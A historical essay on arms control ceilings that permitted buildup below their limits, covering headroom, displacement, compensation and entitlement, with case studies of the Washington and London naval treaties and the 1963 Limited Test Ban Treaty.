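# Arms control ceilings that legitimized weapons buildup below the limit

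## What an arms limit does and does not restrict

An arms control ceiling is an agreed upper limit on something the parties can count or measure, such as the number of missile launchers a state may have, the size of a nuclear test explosion, or the range of a missile it sells abroad. Governments agreed to ceilings on warships in the 1920s and on nuclear missiles in the 1970s, and regulators of artificial intelligence have recently written similar thresholds. A ceiling does not necessarily require reductions. If it is higher than what a state already has, the state may keep building up to the limit, and critics have long complained that such ceilings legitimize the growth they are supposed to prevent.

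On 2 December 1974 President Gerald Ford told reporters about an outline agreement he had reached with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that would limit each side to 2,400 long-range missiles and heavy bombers. According to the White House transcript, *Press Conference No. 5 of the President of the United States* (1974), the first reporter to speak assumed that "this pact permits the nuclear build-up to go ahead" and asked what it would cost. Ford corrected her, saying that the agreement "puts a cap on future build-ups".

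Both remarks could have been right, because a limit can be higher than a state's current forces but lower than the forces it would otherwise have had in ten years. Which remark describes the agreement better depends on what the two governments would have built without it and on everything the limit of 2,400 did not cover.

### Units, levels and parties

The drafters of an arms limit must decide what to count, how much to allow and whom to bind, and each choice leaves something unrestricted, even when the limit is zero. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces set such a limit, and disarmament advocates often praise it for eliminating a whole category of weapons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) points out that the treaty covered only land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and bound only two countries. It did not restrict similar missiles on ships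 or in the hands of a third country.

The nuclear agreements use several terms that are easy to confuse. A warhead is the part of the weapon that explodes. Its yield is the energy of the explosion, measured in kilotons or megatons (thousands or millions of tons of TNT); estimates for the Hiroshima bomb run from about 15 to 20 kilotons. A delivery vehicle carries warheads to the target. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which the United States and the Soviet Union held in the 1970s, the term covered long-range missiles based on land or submarines, and heavy bombers, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)*, a summary by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. A launcher is the silo, submarine tube or vehicle from which a crew fires a missile. *Reflections The SALT Process* (1979), an essay by a member of the US Senate's intelligence committee, called the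 land-based launcher "a hole in the ground" and pointed out that warheads are what kill people.

A missile with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads, which strike separate targets at more or less the same time (Kieninger 2016). *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, Kieninger's paper, describes MIRVs as a cheap way to increase firepower because they multiplied the warheads on existing missile sites. A country can therefore triple its warheads without adding launchers.

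Launchers were nevertheless a convenient unit because the other side could see them, whereas a warhead sits out of sight in the nose of its missile. By the senator's account, each power could count its rival's silos through satellite photography and other monitoring, and could easily establish the numbers of submarines and their tubes. The number of launchers does not necessarily match the number of missiles, however. Asman (1983), in *The Limits of Arm Control*, a Heritage Foundation report sharply critical of SALT, objected that limits on silos left the Soviet Union free to make as many missiles as it liked. Missiles can also be launched without silos. American crews had fired Minuteman missiles, the main US land-based type, from canisters on open pads, with the controls mounted in the back of a jeep.

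Later negotiators did count warheads, using an agreed rule. The 1991 *START Treaty*, as published by the US State Department, assigns each existing missile type an agreed number of warheads and each new type the largest number it has carried in a flight test. The total is therefore a sum of assigned numbers, which may differ from the number of warheads on the missiles. A treaty's definitions also determine which weapons count. Under the *SALT II Treaty*, signed in 1979, a land-based launcher counted as intercontinental only if its missile could fly more than 5,500 kilometres, the shortest distance between the continental parts of the United States and the Soviet Union, so a launcher for a missile with a range of 5,400 kilometres fell outside that category.

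### Four ways to grow

Suppose two states, North and South, agree to have no more than 100 launchers each. Each state has 80 launchers, and each launcher holds one missile with one warhead, so each state starts with 80 warheads. The treaty does not limit warheads, and both states know how to put two or three on a missile. Either state could therefore build 20 more launchers, put three warheads on every missile, and have 300 warheads without violating the treaty.

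The gap of 20 between the ceiling and the launchers North already has is *headroom*. North adds 20 launchers, finishes with 100 launchers and 100 warheads, and complies throughout. *Strategic Arms Limitation after SALT I* made this complaint about the 1974 outline, arguing that its limits would restrict the two sides only after they had built up to them. Putnam makes the point more generally in *Resurrecting Compliance*, where a state that behaves better than a treaty requires can behave worse without breaching it. Headroom gives a government the opportunity to build more weapons but does not explain why it would want to.

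*Displacement* is growth in something an agreement leaves unlimited, in place of growth in what it limits. Suppose North's general staff wants 150 warheads and had planned to reach that number by building 70 more launchers, but the treaty allows only 20. North builds the 20, then puts three warheads on each of 25 missiles and one on each of the other 75, which gives it 150. The force has a different make-up from the one the staff planned but the same striking power. Gerard Smith, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave a similar warning in 1969 while arguing for a ban on MIRVs. In a passage that Kieninger quotes, he said that if weapon systems are left unrestricted, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". If North would have fitted the triple warheads whatever the treaty allowed, the extra warheads are not displacement, because they did not take the place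 of anything the treaty limited.

With *compensation*, the growth begins in domestic politics. North's military chiefs dislike the treaty, but the government needs them to speak for it in the legislature. They agree in exchange for a new two-warhead missile for 40 of the launchers, which the legislature had refused to fund the year before. Launchers stay at 80 and warheads rise to 120. In *Politics over Promise*, a study of the domestic obstacles to arms control in the United States, Miller (1984) regards such bargains as ordinary. He writes that internal critics "will usually have to be paid for their public support". They receive weapons programmes in return, and the military has considerable bargaining power because senators listen to it and a third of the Senate plus one can block a treaty. The programmes need not involve the kind of weapon under negotiation, so North's chiefs could have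 asked for tanks instead.

*Entitlement* means treating the permitted level as a right, or as a level that a state ought to reach. Before the treaty, South thought 80 launchers were plenty. After the signing, its defence minister tells parliament that the country is 20 short of the agreed figure and that North may have all 100, and parliament approves the money. Ford came close to this reasoning when he said at his press conference that the United States had "an obligation to stay up to that ceiling". South now has 100 launchers, as North did after filling its headroom, but the treaty prompted South's buildup, while North was carrying out a plan it already had. Only records of what each government intended before the treaty would show this difference.

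### Failing to stop, excusing, causing

People who object to ceilings tend to combine three claims: that the limit failed to stop growth, that it made growth respectable, and that it caused growth. William Van Cleave, one of the American negotiators of the first SALT agreement, told a Senate committee in 1979 that improvements to Soviet missiles were "not only allowed but encouraged" by it, in testimony that Asman cites. Anyone can check the agreement's text to see whether it allowed the improvements, but not whether it encouraged them, because that depends on why Soviet planners made them.

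Showing that a limit failed to stop growth requires counting the same thing before and after the signing. This is usually the easiest of the claims to establish, but it shows little, because forces that grew by a quarter under a ceiling might have doubled without one. The word "failed" also assumes that stopping growth was the whole aim, when often it was only part of it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes agreements meant to bring about disarmament, to make the military balance more stable, and to secure an advantage over a rival. A negotiator who cares about stability may want fewer large land-based missiles, because an enemy can target and destroy them, but accept more missiles on submarines, which are hard to find. The treaty can achieve what that negotiator wanted even if the total number of missiles rises.

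By the early 1980s it was common to charge that arms treaties made growth respectable. This charge concerns how people argued for weapons, so the evidence for it is in speeches, hearings and votes. Miller reports that many liberals had by then decided that strategic arms control "simply legitimized the continuing arms race", while many conservatives believed it was camouflage for a Soviet buildup. The senator's essay accused both powers of racing ahead and using the treaty to justify it. Quotations from ministers who cite a treaty in support of a new missile are easy to collect, but they are weak evidence, because officials defend their programmes with any argument available and a missile that already has majority support gains nothing from another one. Stronger evidence would be opponents who dropped their objections and gave the treaty as the reason, or a weapon that a legislature rejected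 before the signing and funded afterwards because the treaty allowed it.

A limit caused growth only if there would have been less growth without it. Showing this depends entirely on the *counterfactual*, what would probably have happened without the agreement, which nobody can observe. The claim that a limit failed to stop growth doesn't require a counterfactual, and documents alone can partly support the claim that a limit made growth respectable. The senator, though hostile to SALT, conceded that the arsenals might have grown either more slowly or faster without the treaties.

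Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, propose judging a treaty by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. For want of anything better, they suggest estimating that from either the situation at the signing or a projection of the yearly rate of change before it. They call both estimates crude, and in the invented case the choice between them can change the conclusion. Suppose North has 80 launchers at the signing and 100 five years later, an increase of 20. If it had been adding 10 launchers a year before the signing, it was on course for 130, so by this estimate the treaty has kept it from building 30. If it had been adding two a year, it was on course for 90, and the treaty may have encouraged the 10 launchers that the trend does not explain.

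North's three-warhead missile did not exist before the signing, so a historian has no earlier growth rate to project and would have to look for plans in research budgets, test schedules and staff papers that predate the talks. These might show that the missile was already on order, in which case the treaty did not create it. Or the staff may have rejected it as too expensive and taken it up only when the ceiling ruled out the cheaper option of digging more silos. Even then, North has only the 150 warheads it always wanted. The treaty would have caused a larger arsenal only if something further happened, for example if North, having paid to develop the missile, went on to install it in all 100 launchers and ended with 300 warheads.

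States also choose which treaties to sign, which makes it harder to tell what effect a ceiling had. Some scholars took high rates of compliance as a sign that treaties need little enforcement. Downs and colleagues replied that governments mostly sign agreements that require little of them, and then comply. They compared those scholars to a school board member who judges an orchestra by counting its mistakes, when an orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals can make few mistakes by playing Haydn and avoiding Mahler. Similarly, a government that intends to build more weapons will hold out for a high ceiling and then build. An observer who sees larger arsenals follow high ceilings may blame the ceilings, although the same plans led to both.

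Claims made at the time about what would have happened without a treaty are also of limited help, because most came from people trying to promote or defeat one. Ford said the new ceilings were well below the forces otherwise expected. Asman saw no reason to believe that the Soviet Union would have armed more without SALT, and he cited the admission by the treaty's defenders that they did not know what it would have done. That admission supports his case less than he supposed, because it also leaves open the possibility that the treaty made a difference.

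Assessing a particular limit starts with comparing the ceiling to the forces each party had at signing and those it already planned. The next questions are what the chosen unit left uncounted and what grew afterwards, within the limit or outside it. It also matters whether a government promised new weapons at home to win support for the agreement, and whether officials came to treat the permitted level as an entitlement or a target. Determining whether the limit caused the growth, was used to justify it, or only failed to stop it requires estimating how much would have happened anyway.

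## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 and the 10,000-ton cruiser

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan planned fleets of very large battleships, but neither the British nor the Japanese government could afford a race to build them. The three countries met France and Italy in Washington in November 1921, and all five signed a treaty the following February. It limited the total tonnage of each navy's aircraft carriers and *capital ships* (battleships and the faster battle cruisers). It set no total for smaller warships, so a navy could have as many cruisers as it liked, provided that none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches in calibre. Cruisers scout for a battle fleet and protect or attack merchant shipping. They normally displaced between 6,000 and 7,500 tons at the time, so navies could build larger cruisers as well as more of them.

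### The cut in battleships

*Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), the treaty text printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, limits capital ships to 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. It limits carriers to 135,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 81,000 for Japan, and 60,000 each for France and Italy. The parties also agreed to start no new capital ships for ten years, except two British ships and some French and Italian replacements.

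These ceilings were lower than the fleets that the three largest navies had or were building. *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944* (Walsh, 1944), a history by the chairman of the US Senate's naval committee, counts 30 American ships scrapped, 11 of them still under construction. A U.S. Naval Institute article (1966) counts 31 and overstates the contrast by claiming that no other signatory made a comparable sacrifice. The treaty's replacement tables, which ibiblio reproduces, list about twenty older British ships for scrapping and four more that Britain was building or had planned. The Japanese table includes six unfinished ships and a programme of eight that Japan had not yet begun.

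The treaty could easily have been much looser. The General Board, the committee of senior officers that advised the US Navy on its ships, first proposed ceilings of 1,000,000 tons each for the American and British battle fleets and 600,000 for the Japanese (Braisted 1991, *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*). Charles Evans Hughes, the secretary of state, chose a plan to "stop now" at roughly half those levels. Congress might never have paid for the million tons, so not all of the difference can be credited to the treaty. But under the Board's figures, all three navies could have kept building battleships for years without violating the treaty.

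Fanning (1994), in *Peace and Disarmament*, a history of the naval conferences, calls the ten-year pause a "sham" because the powers converted some of the condemned hulls into aircraft carriers. This seems too harsh, since the treaty allowed each power only two such conversions, within its carrier total, and the number of battleships kept falling. In the London treaty of 1930, the three largest navies agreed to extend the pause to the end of 1936 and dispose of nine more capital ships (*International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, NavWeaps). This reduced the American fleet from 18 capital ships to 15, the British from 20 to 15 and the Japanese from ten to nine.

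### How the largest permitted cruiser became the usual one

The Washington delegates had hoped to limit the total tonnage of smaller ships too. By Fanning's account, France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, and Britain then refused to limit the cruisers and destroyers it would need against them. Hughes settled for a limit on the size and guns of each ship.

Naval staffs soon designed their cruisers to the treaty maximum. Any rival could now build a 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns, and a smaller ship might have to fight it. An American writer in an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1931) said navies wanted these "treaty cruisers" because their rivals had them and because they were "the biggest and most powerful ships allowed in their class". He thought the type was poor because it was slower than many of the light cruisers it was supposed to catch, too weak to survive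 near battleships, and unsupported by anything European navies had learned in the war.

Other officers doubted the 8-inch gun. A 6-inch shell weighed 100 pounds and a sailor could load it by hand, but an 8-inch shell weighed 250 pounds and needed machinery, which slowed the rate of fire. In 1926 the Royal Navy's director of gunnery development halfheartedly suggested abolishing the 8-inch gun. In 1929 Admiral Hilary Jones, the US Navy's authority on arms limitation and a champion of the heavy cruiser, had to value each gun for the negotiators. He rated the 6-inch gun at 0.96, compared with 1.00 for the 8-inch gun.

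The British nevertheless built only the heavier type. In July 1930 the minister for the navy told Parliament that Britain had laid down no cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less since 1918, according to Hansard (1930), the official record of debates. This was partly because Britain already owned dozens of light cruisers from the war. But the navy also kept ordering 8-inch guns despite its doubts about them, probably in response to what the treaty allowed its rivals to build.

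American plans for a large cruiser largely shaped the treaty limit, rather than the reverse. During the war Britain had designed the Hawkins class, ships of 9,750 tons with 7.5-inch guns, to hunt German raiders. American officers in London admired them, and in 1920 Rear Admiral Thomas Badger presented the General Board with a plan for ten cruisers of 10,000 tons. The Board endorsed the 8-inch gun in 1921, and the limits Hughes proposed that December followed its advice. The US Navy had few bases in the Pacific and wanted ships that could cross it. The treaty ceiling therefore fitted a design it already favoured, much as Downs and colleagues would expect of governments that choose their own treaties. The treaty changed navies more when they had less use for such a ship.

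### Cruiser numbers between the wars

Cruiser counts depend on which ships one includes. Hansard (1928) records a fall from 112 British cruisers in 1914 to 51 in 1928, and from 35 American cruisers to 32. These totals fell while the new type spread, and many of the ships that disappeared were obsolete. A 1925 press count in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, covers only modern cruisers. Ministers' answers in Hansard (1927, 1930) give later figures, and a newspaper report in Papers Past adds the Japanese total for 1930.

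| | British Empire | United States | Japan | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern cruisers of all types, 1925 | 40 | 9 | 19 | Papers Past |
| Cruisers of all types under construction, February 1927 | 11 | 2 | 6 | Hansard |
| 8-inch cruisers built, building or planned, 1927 | 13 | 8 | 8 | Braisted |
| The same, before the London treaty of 1930 | 18 | 23 | 12 | Hansard; Papers Past |
| London ceiling on 8-inch cruisers | 15 (146,800 tons) | 18 (180,000 tons) | 12 (108,400 tons) | NavWeaps |

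The American allowance under the London treaty averaged exactly 10,000 tons per cruiser. Japan's averaged about 9,000 tons, so some Japanese cruisers were smaller than the maximum.

Walsh writes that between the Washington conference and the start of 1929, Japan laid down or funded 125 naval vessels, France 119, Italy 82, Britain 74 and the United States 11. These totals count small vessels the same as cruisers, and Walsh had used them in the Senate to argue for a bigger American navy, but they show that building continued in the classes whose totals the treaty did not limit.

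It is harder to establish whether cruisers took the place of the forbidden battleships. The 1966 article from the U.S. Naval Institute asserts that the other powers moved the money and shipyard capacity they had saved on capital ships into cruisers and destroyers. Fanning agrees that the battleship pause made cruisers more important, but he also describes causes that had little to do with the treaty. Japan's 1920 building plan, drawn up before the conference, included twelve cruisers. Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, announced new cruisers in 1923 partly to relieve unemployment in the naval yards. According to Cambridge University Press, Winston Churchill, as finance minister, tried to slow the programme but lost to Admiral Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, whose allies in the Conservative Party persuaded Baldwin to compromise.

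Britain's wartime ships were also wearing out. In Hansard (1924), a minister explained that the navy counted each year of war service as two, and that by 1929 the Empire would have only 28 light cruisers less than 15 years old. Britain would have had to replace many cruisers with or without a treaty, but it might not have replaced them with 10,000-ton ships.

### Saving weight, and hiding it

Fitting 8-inch guns, high speed and a long range into 10,000 tons was difficult. The treaty's definition of tonnage helped, because it counted only *standard displacement*, the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel or reserve boiler water. Designers could therefore add fuel for the Pacific without counting it toward the limit, though larger tanks still needed a larger hull. The first two American treaty cruisers had a standard displacement of about 9,100 tons and displaced 11,500 tons fully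 loaded.

Much of the remaining saving came from armour. In 1921 the General Board wanted a splinter-proof enclosure for the bridge, a waterline armour belt to protect the machinery, and little else. The British officer in charge of ship procurement complained in 1926 that the new Kent and London classes had too many guns and too little protection, especially around the magazines. The 1931 U.S. Naval Institute article warned that treaty cruisers "cannot long survive contact with each other".

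A navy could also build a heavier ship and declare a lower displacement. Fanning reports that Japanese cruisers exceeded the treaty limits while those limits were still in force, and that cheating became common as tension rose in the later 1930s. The London treaty required each party to report the displacement and dimensions of its new ships. Rival navies could count the cruisers, but they had only poor intelligence with which to check the reported figures.

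Some understatement of tonnage was legal, because the Washington treaty let navies keep their existing ratings for ships already completed. In 1927 the British disclosed that their capital ships, which the treaty listed at 580,450 tons, came to about 604,000 by the standard measure.

Germany faced a similar limit under the Treaty of Versailles (1919), which barred it from building battleships of more than 10,000 tons. Germany had not signed the Washington treaty, so the 8-inch limit on guns did not apply, and its designers put 11-inch guns on the *Deutschland*, the first of the "pocket battleships". The 1931 article described the ship as possibly the only match for a treaty cruiser apart from the world's seven battle cruisers.

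### From Geneva to London

In 1927 President Calvin Coolidge brought Britain and Japan to a conference in Geneva to limit total cruiser tonnage. The Americans proposed 250,000 to 300,000 tons each for themselves and the British, and up to 180,000 for Japan. Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history site, remarks that a limit around the lower American figure conveniently fitted the cruisers the US Navy planned to acquire. The British wanted a strict limit on cruisers with 8-inch guns, but at least 70 cruisers in all to guard their trade routes, most of them smaller ships with 6-inch guns. Jones calculated that the British fleet would total about 600,000 tons. The conference ended in August without an agreement.

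Britain then decided to postpone two of the three cruisers planned for that year, citing what it had learned at Geneva, according to Hansard (1927). The American programme, by contrast, grew from 8 heavy cruisers to 23 by February 1929. With the navy's ten existing lighter ships, this came to just over 300,000 tons, roughly the ceiling the Americans had proposed. Nearly all of the ships would have been legal if the other powers had accepted that proposal. The failure at Geneva may have helped the navy get funding, but the size of the programme matched what the Board had already wanted.

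At London the three powers finally limited how many heavy cruisers each could have, and the growth in numbers stopped. Britain gave up three it had planned, and Japan stayed at twelve. The United States agreed to finish no more than 15 before 1936, with an option on three more.

The London treaty of 1930 still left room for cruiser fleets to grow. It set a separate limit on the total tonnage of light cruisers, those with 6-inch guns, but each ship could displace up to 10,000 tons. France and Italy did not accept the cruiser limits, and a clause allowed Britain, the United States or Japan to exceed its total if it thought that shipbuilding by a country outside the treaty threatened its security. In 1936, Britain and the United States agreed to a second London treaty, which capped new light cruisers at 8,000 tons.

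### Building up to treaty strength

The American navy spent most of this period below its limits because Congress would not pay for more ships. According to the 1966 article, the treaties permitted the United States 1,186,000 tons of warships, and it had 1,038,660 at the end of 1933. But 288 of its 372 ships were past the age at which the treaties allowed replacement, and its modern ships came to 708,550 tons, about 60 per cent of the limit.

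Supporters of a larger navy described the gap between the existing fleet and the treaty limits as something the country was owed. During the debate on the London treaty in 1930, Walsh proposed that the Senate endorse building nearly all the cruisers, carriers, destroyers and submarines the treaty permitted. The proposal failed, although the treaty's backers promised to help bring the navy up to what Walsh called its "entitled treaty strength". In 1932 the Senate passed a bill to that effect by 44 votes to 21, but the House did not act on it.

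In March 1934 Congress passed the Vinson-Trammell Act, which made the treaty ceiling national policy. *An Act To establish the composition of the United States Navy* (1934) fixes the navy's composition "at the limit prescribed by those treaties". The act authorized an aircraft carrier, 99,200 tons of destroyers and 35,530 tons of submarines, in addition to cruisers that Congress had already approved. *The Vinson-Trammel Act*, an encyclopedia entry, puts the total at 102 warships over eight years. President Franklin Roosevelt, in his *Statement Regarding the Signing of the Vinson Navy Bill* (1934), stressed that Congress had approved building "up to and not beyond" the treaty limits and had not yet appropriated any money. Most of the new ships would replace old ones.

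This is a clear example of entitlement, but it is weaker evidence that the treaties caused the ships to be built. Congress had declined to build to the same limits in 1930 and again in 1932. By 1934 Japan had seized Manchuria and left the League of Nations, and the Depression had made shipbuilding attractive as a source of jobs. Roosevelt had already set aside $238 million of relief money in 1933 for 32 ships, which the navy was to build over the next three years. Still, some admirals thought a ceiling useful in dealing with Congress. Fanning reports that before the second London conference Admiral William Standley thought a new treaty offered the best chance of getting money to build up to its limits.

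Andrade, in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, concludes that naval strategists found the treaty limits much easier to live with than Congress's neglect of the navy. On this account, the ceilings restrained the United States only slightly for most of the period, and by 1934 they were a convenient target to build toward.

Japan asked for a higher ratio of battleships and heavy cruisers and for equality in lighter ships. When it did not get them, it gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. National pride was part of the reason, since the ratios marked Japan as the lesser power, but a navy that did not want to build more would have had less reason to leave. The limits expired at the end of 1936. Japan then built rapidly towards parity, and by 1941 it had more aircraft carrier strength than either the United States or Britain, though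 the Washington treaty had limited its carrier tonnage to three-fifths of theirs. In May 1938 Congress raised the American navy's authorized tonnage by about 23 per cent, the first increase above the old treaty limits.

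## The 1963 test ban and the move to underground testing

On 5 August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow, banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They could still test weapon designs and their effects underground, with no limit on the number or size of explosions, provided that no radioactive debris left the country. Unlike the naval treaties, which set limits by type of weapon, the test ban restricted where governments could test, so a government could keep its programme by moving its tests underground.

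The signatories presented the treaty as a first step, declaring in its preamble that they sought an end to all nuclear test explosions and would continue negotiating towards one. They had spent nearly five years trying to agree on a complete ban, and they settled for a partial one because they could not agree on how to catch a country that secretly tested underground.

### Why the treaty exempted underground tests

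A nuclear test in the open air spreads radioactive material that other countries can collect far away. An underground test mainly produces a tremor, which may look like a small earthquake. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive, begins its account with a conference of scientists in Geneva in the summer of 1958. The scientists concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. They left unclear who would staff the posts and who would decide when inspectors should visit the site of a suspicious tremor. The three nuclear powers stopped testing that autumn and began to negotiate.

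In January 1959 the American government announced that seismic instruments would leave many more tremors unexplained than the Geneva scientists had thought. This was wrong because the US Air Force had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and its work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years. The Americans wanted inspectors to check about a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory, so the overestimate would have led them to ask for more inspections than they needed.

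The Americans first asked for 20 inspections a year, later for eight to ten, and by the end President John F. Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept two or three at most. He suspected the inspectors would be spies and wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

The exemption also suited people who wanted to keep testing. In September 1958 Edward Teller, the physicist who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, asked that any partial ban allow underground tests. A few months later John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed American nuclear weapons, proposed banning tests in the air and allowing underground ones until the parties agreed on inspections. President Dwight Eisenhower offered the Soviet Union a similar deal in April 1959, but Khrushchev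 refused it and kept rejecting a partial ban until the late spring of 1963. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, had warned that any permitted testing would give a loophole to countries that did not yet have the bomb.

Like the cruiser limit of 1922, the rule matched what American officials had already requested. But their wishes probably mattered less here, because the dispute over inspections would have kept underground tests out of the treaty anyway.

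### The Joint Chiefs' conditions

The treaty needed the US Senate's approval, and Burr and Montford judge that opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, would have doomed it. In April 1963 the chiefs had argued that the United States could stay ahead only through "an energetic test program in all environments". Four months later they endorsed the treaty, which banned tests everywhere except underground.

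The *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a secret paper of 12 August, lists the Joint Chiefs of Staff's three conditions for accepting a ban. The treaty must not leave the Soviet Union with an important technical lead that the United States could not overcome, successful cheating must not seriously upset the military balance, and withdrawal must be easy. A treaty could fail either of the first two conditions only if it brought adequate advantages elsewhere.

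The chiefs judged that this treaty failed the first criterion. They thought the Soviet Union was probably ahead in weapons of very high yield and that the United States could not catch up without atmospheric tests, but the Soviet Union could use underground tests to catch up in small battlefield weapons, where the Americans probably led. Political advantages persuaded the chiefs. The treaty might widen the split between Moscow and Beijing, and it might slow the spread of nuclear weapons. It also helped that the chiefs had never attached much importance to the very large weapons the treaty would prevent them from developing.

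They then listed four safeguards that would make the remaining risks acceptable:

1. "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing underground nuclear test programs", to improve American weapons in every militarily important area;
2. modern weapons laboratories, with research programmes that would attract and keep scientists;
3. the facilities to resume atmospheric testing promptly;
4. better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

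The chiefs wrote that their most serious reservation, ahead of any about technology, was "the fear of a euphoria in the West" that would make Americans and their allies less willing to keep paying for defence.

Kennedy accepted the terms. In a letter to the Senate's two party leaders on 10 September, he gave "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" that included the safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. The letter helped win over Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, whose support brought the rest of the votes the treaty needed. The Senate approved it by 80 to 19 two weeks later. This was compensation almost exactly as Miller described it, since the military had set its conditions in writing and the president had agreed to them in writing before the Senate voted.

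It is less clear how much more testing the bargain produced. The United States conducted 57 underground tests in 1962 and 43 in 1963, then averaged 45 a year from 1964 to 1970. The first safeguard therefore seems to have protected an existing programme from the decline the chiefs feared, at least in its early years. The third safeguard cost money for more than a decade and led to no tests. President Ford reduced it in 1976 to a "basic capability" to resume atmospheric testing, and Congress barred further spending on it in 1993.

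### Did testing increase?

The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 178 tests by all countries in 1962, the most in any year. The averages below come from yearly counts by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* (1997). The averages leave out 1959 and 1960, when neither country tested, and 1963, when the treaty took effect.

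| Average tests per year | US, atmospheric | US, underground | Soviet, atmospheric | Soviet, underground | Both countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–58 | 20.8 | 2.8 | 10.3 | 0 | 33.8 |
| 1961–62 | 19.5 | 33.5 | 68.0 | 1.0 | 122.0 |
| 1964–70 | 0 | 44.9 | 0 | 15.7 | 60.6 |
| 1971–80 | 0 | 20.7 | 0 | 23.5 | 44.2 |

*The atmospheric columns include a few underwater tests.*

The yearly rate of testing under the treaty in 1964–70 was about 80 per cent higher than in 1951–58, but half that of 1961–62. Critics of the treaty can cite the first comparison and defenders the second, but both baselines are poor because each includes a rush of tests. The two countries carried out 111 of the 270 tests of 1951–58 in the final year, just before they stopped for the talks. The tests of 1961 and 1962 followed a pause of almost three years, which the Soviet Union ended during the Berlin crisis.

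The two countries averaged 43 tests a year from 1951 to 1962, including the pause. Testing was about 40 per cent above that average in the first seven years after the treaty, and returned to roughly that level in the 1970s. Downs and colleagues' other crude method, projecting the earlier trend, is no use here because the yearly total rose from 18 tests in 1951 to 111 in 1958 and then fell to zero.

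The United States accounted for the entire increase in testing after 1963. Its average rose from about 25 tests a year in 1951–62 to 45 in 1964–70, while the Soviet average fell slightly. But the United States had begun moving its tests underground before the treaty. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, Kennedy responded within weeks with underground tests and held back atmospheric ones until the following spring. By 1962 the United States was testing underground more often than it would in any year under the treaty.

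The Soviet Union is a better example of displacement. It had conducted only two underground tests by the end of 1962, then conducted nine in 1964 and 19 in 1969. But the underground tests replaced only a small part of the atmospheric programme of 1961–62.

Counting tests also gives a one-kiloton explosion the same weight as the 15-megaton American Bravo test of 1954. Estimates put the total yield of all countries' tests at about 545 megatons in the atmosphere and 90 underground. The Arms Control Association counts 528 atmospheric and 1,528 underground tests, so the average yield was about one megaton in the atmosphere and 59 kilotons underground. Underground tests made up three-quarters of the explosions but only about a seventh of the energy. Even if the atmospheric estimate were 100 megatons too high, the average atmospheric test would still be more than ten times as large as the average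 underground one.

Yield in the open air is the better measure of harm from fallout, but a much weaker measure of progress in weapons, since designers can learn a great deal from a small explosion. After 1963 the two governments stopped most of the contamination they had been causing but kept developing new warheads.

### Leaks from underground tests

Underground tests sometimes *vented*, releasing radioactive gas and particles through the ground. The treaty prohibited explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. Some American officials had foreseen the problem, but the negotiators never discussed how to interpret the clause. The Soviet government later took the clause to cover only particles, while the American government included gases.

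The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) documents the disputes that followed. In January 1965 American aircraft or ground stations in the Far East picked up debris from a Soviet test, and the Soviet ambassador denied that any had crossed the border. In April 1966 an American test called Pin Stripe opened a crack in the Nevada desert, and a cloud of radioactive gas drifted towards the Midwest. Officials temporarily kept a herd of dairy cows from grazing. The Atomic Energy Commission later found no risk to health.

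The worst American leak came from the Baneberry test of 18 December 1970. The device was hundreds of feet underground, but the explosion opened a fissure 315 feet long and sent a radioactive cloud to a height of 8,000 feet. Officials evacuated hundreds of workers, 86 of whom needed decontamination, and Canadian authorities detected radioactive particles in Canada. The United States suspended underground testing for six months and improved its containment methods. Soviet tests continued to leak, often releasing larger amounts.

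Both governments had reason to keep quiet about venting from underground tests. In December 1971 a State Department official told a British diplomat that Soviet tests had vented six times in the past year. He said the Americans wanted to remind the Soviets of the "gentlemen's agreement against publicizing venting incidents", though he may have meant a habit rather than an explicit deal. The Americans wanted partly to limit public opposition to nuclear testing in general. The US government did not acknowledge its years of secret protests to the Soviets until after the Chernobyl accident in 1986.

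This secrecy is some of the best evidence that the treaty helped make underground testing respectable. Fallout had been the public's main objection to testing. Once the two governments could say they had dealt with it, each had an interest in concealing the other's leaks, even though some may have violated the treaty.

### Routine tests and the case for the treaty

Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers develop nuclear arms "by making underground nuclear tests a routine event". In 1971 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, credited the tests since 1963 with much of the value of two new missiles, Poseidon and Minuteman III. He said that without those tests, American systems would have been at best a fraction as effective against defended targets. Walske had an interest in praising the programme, but he was describing what the chiefs had asked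 for in their first safeguard.

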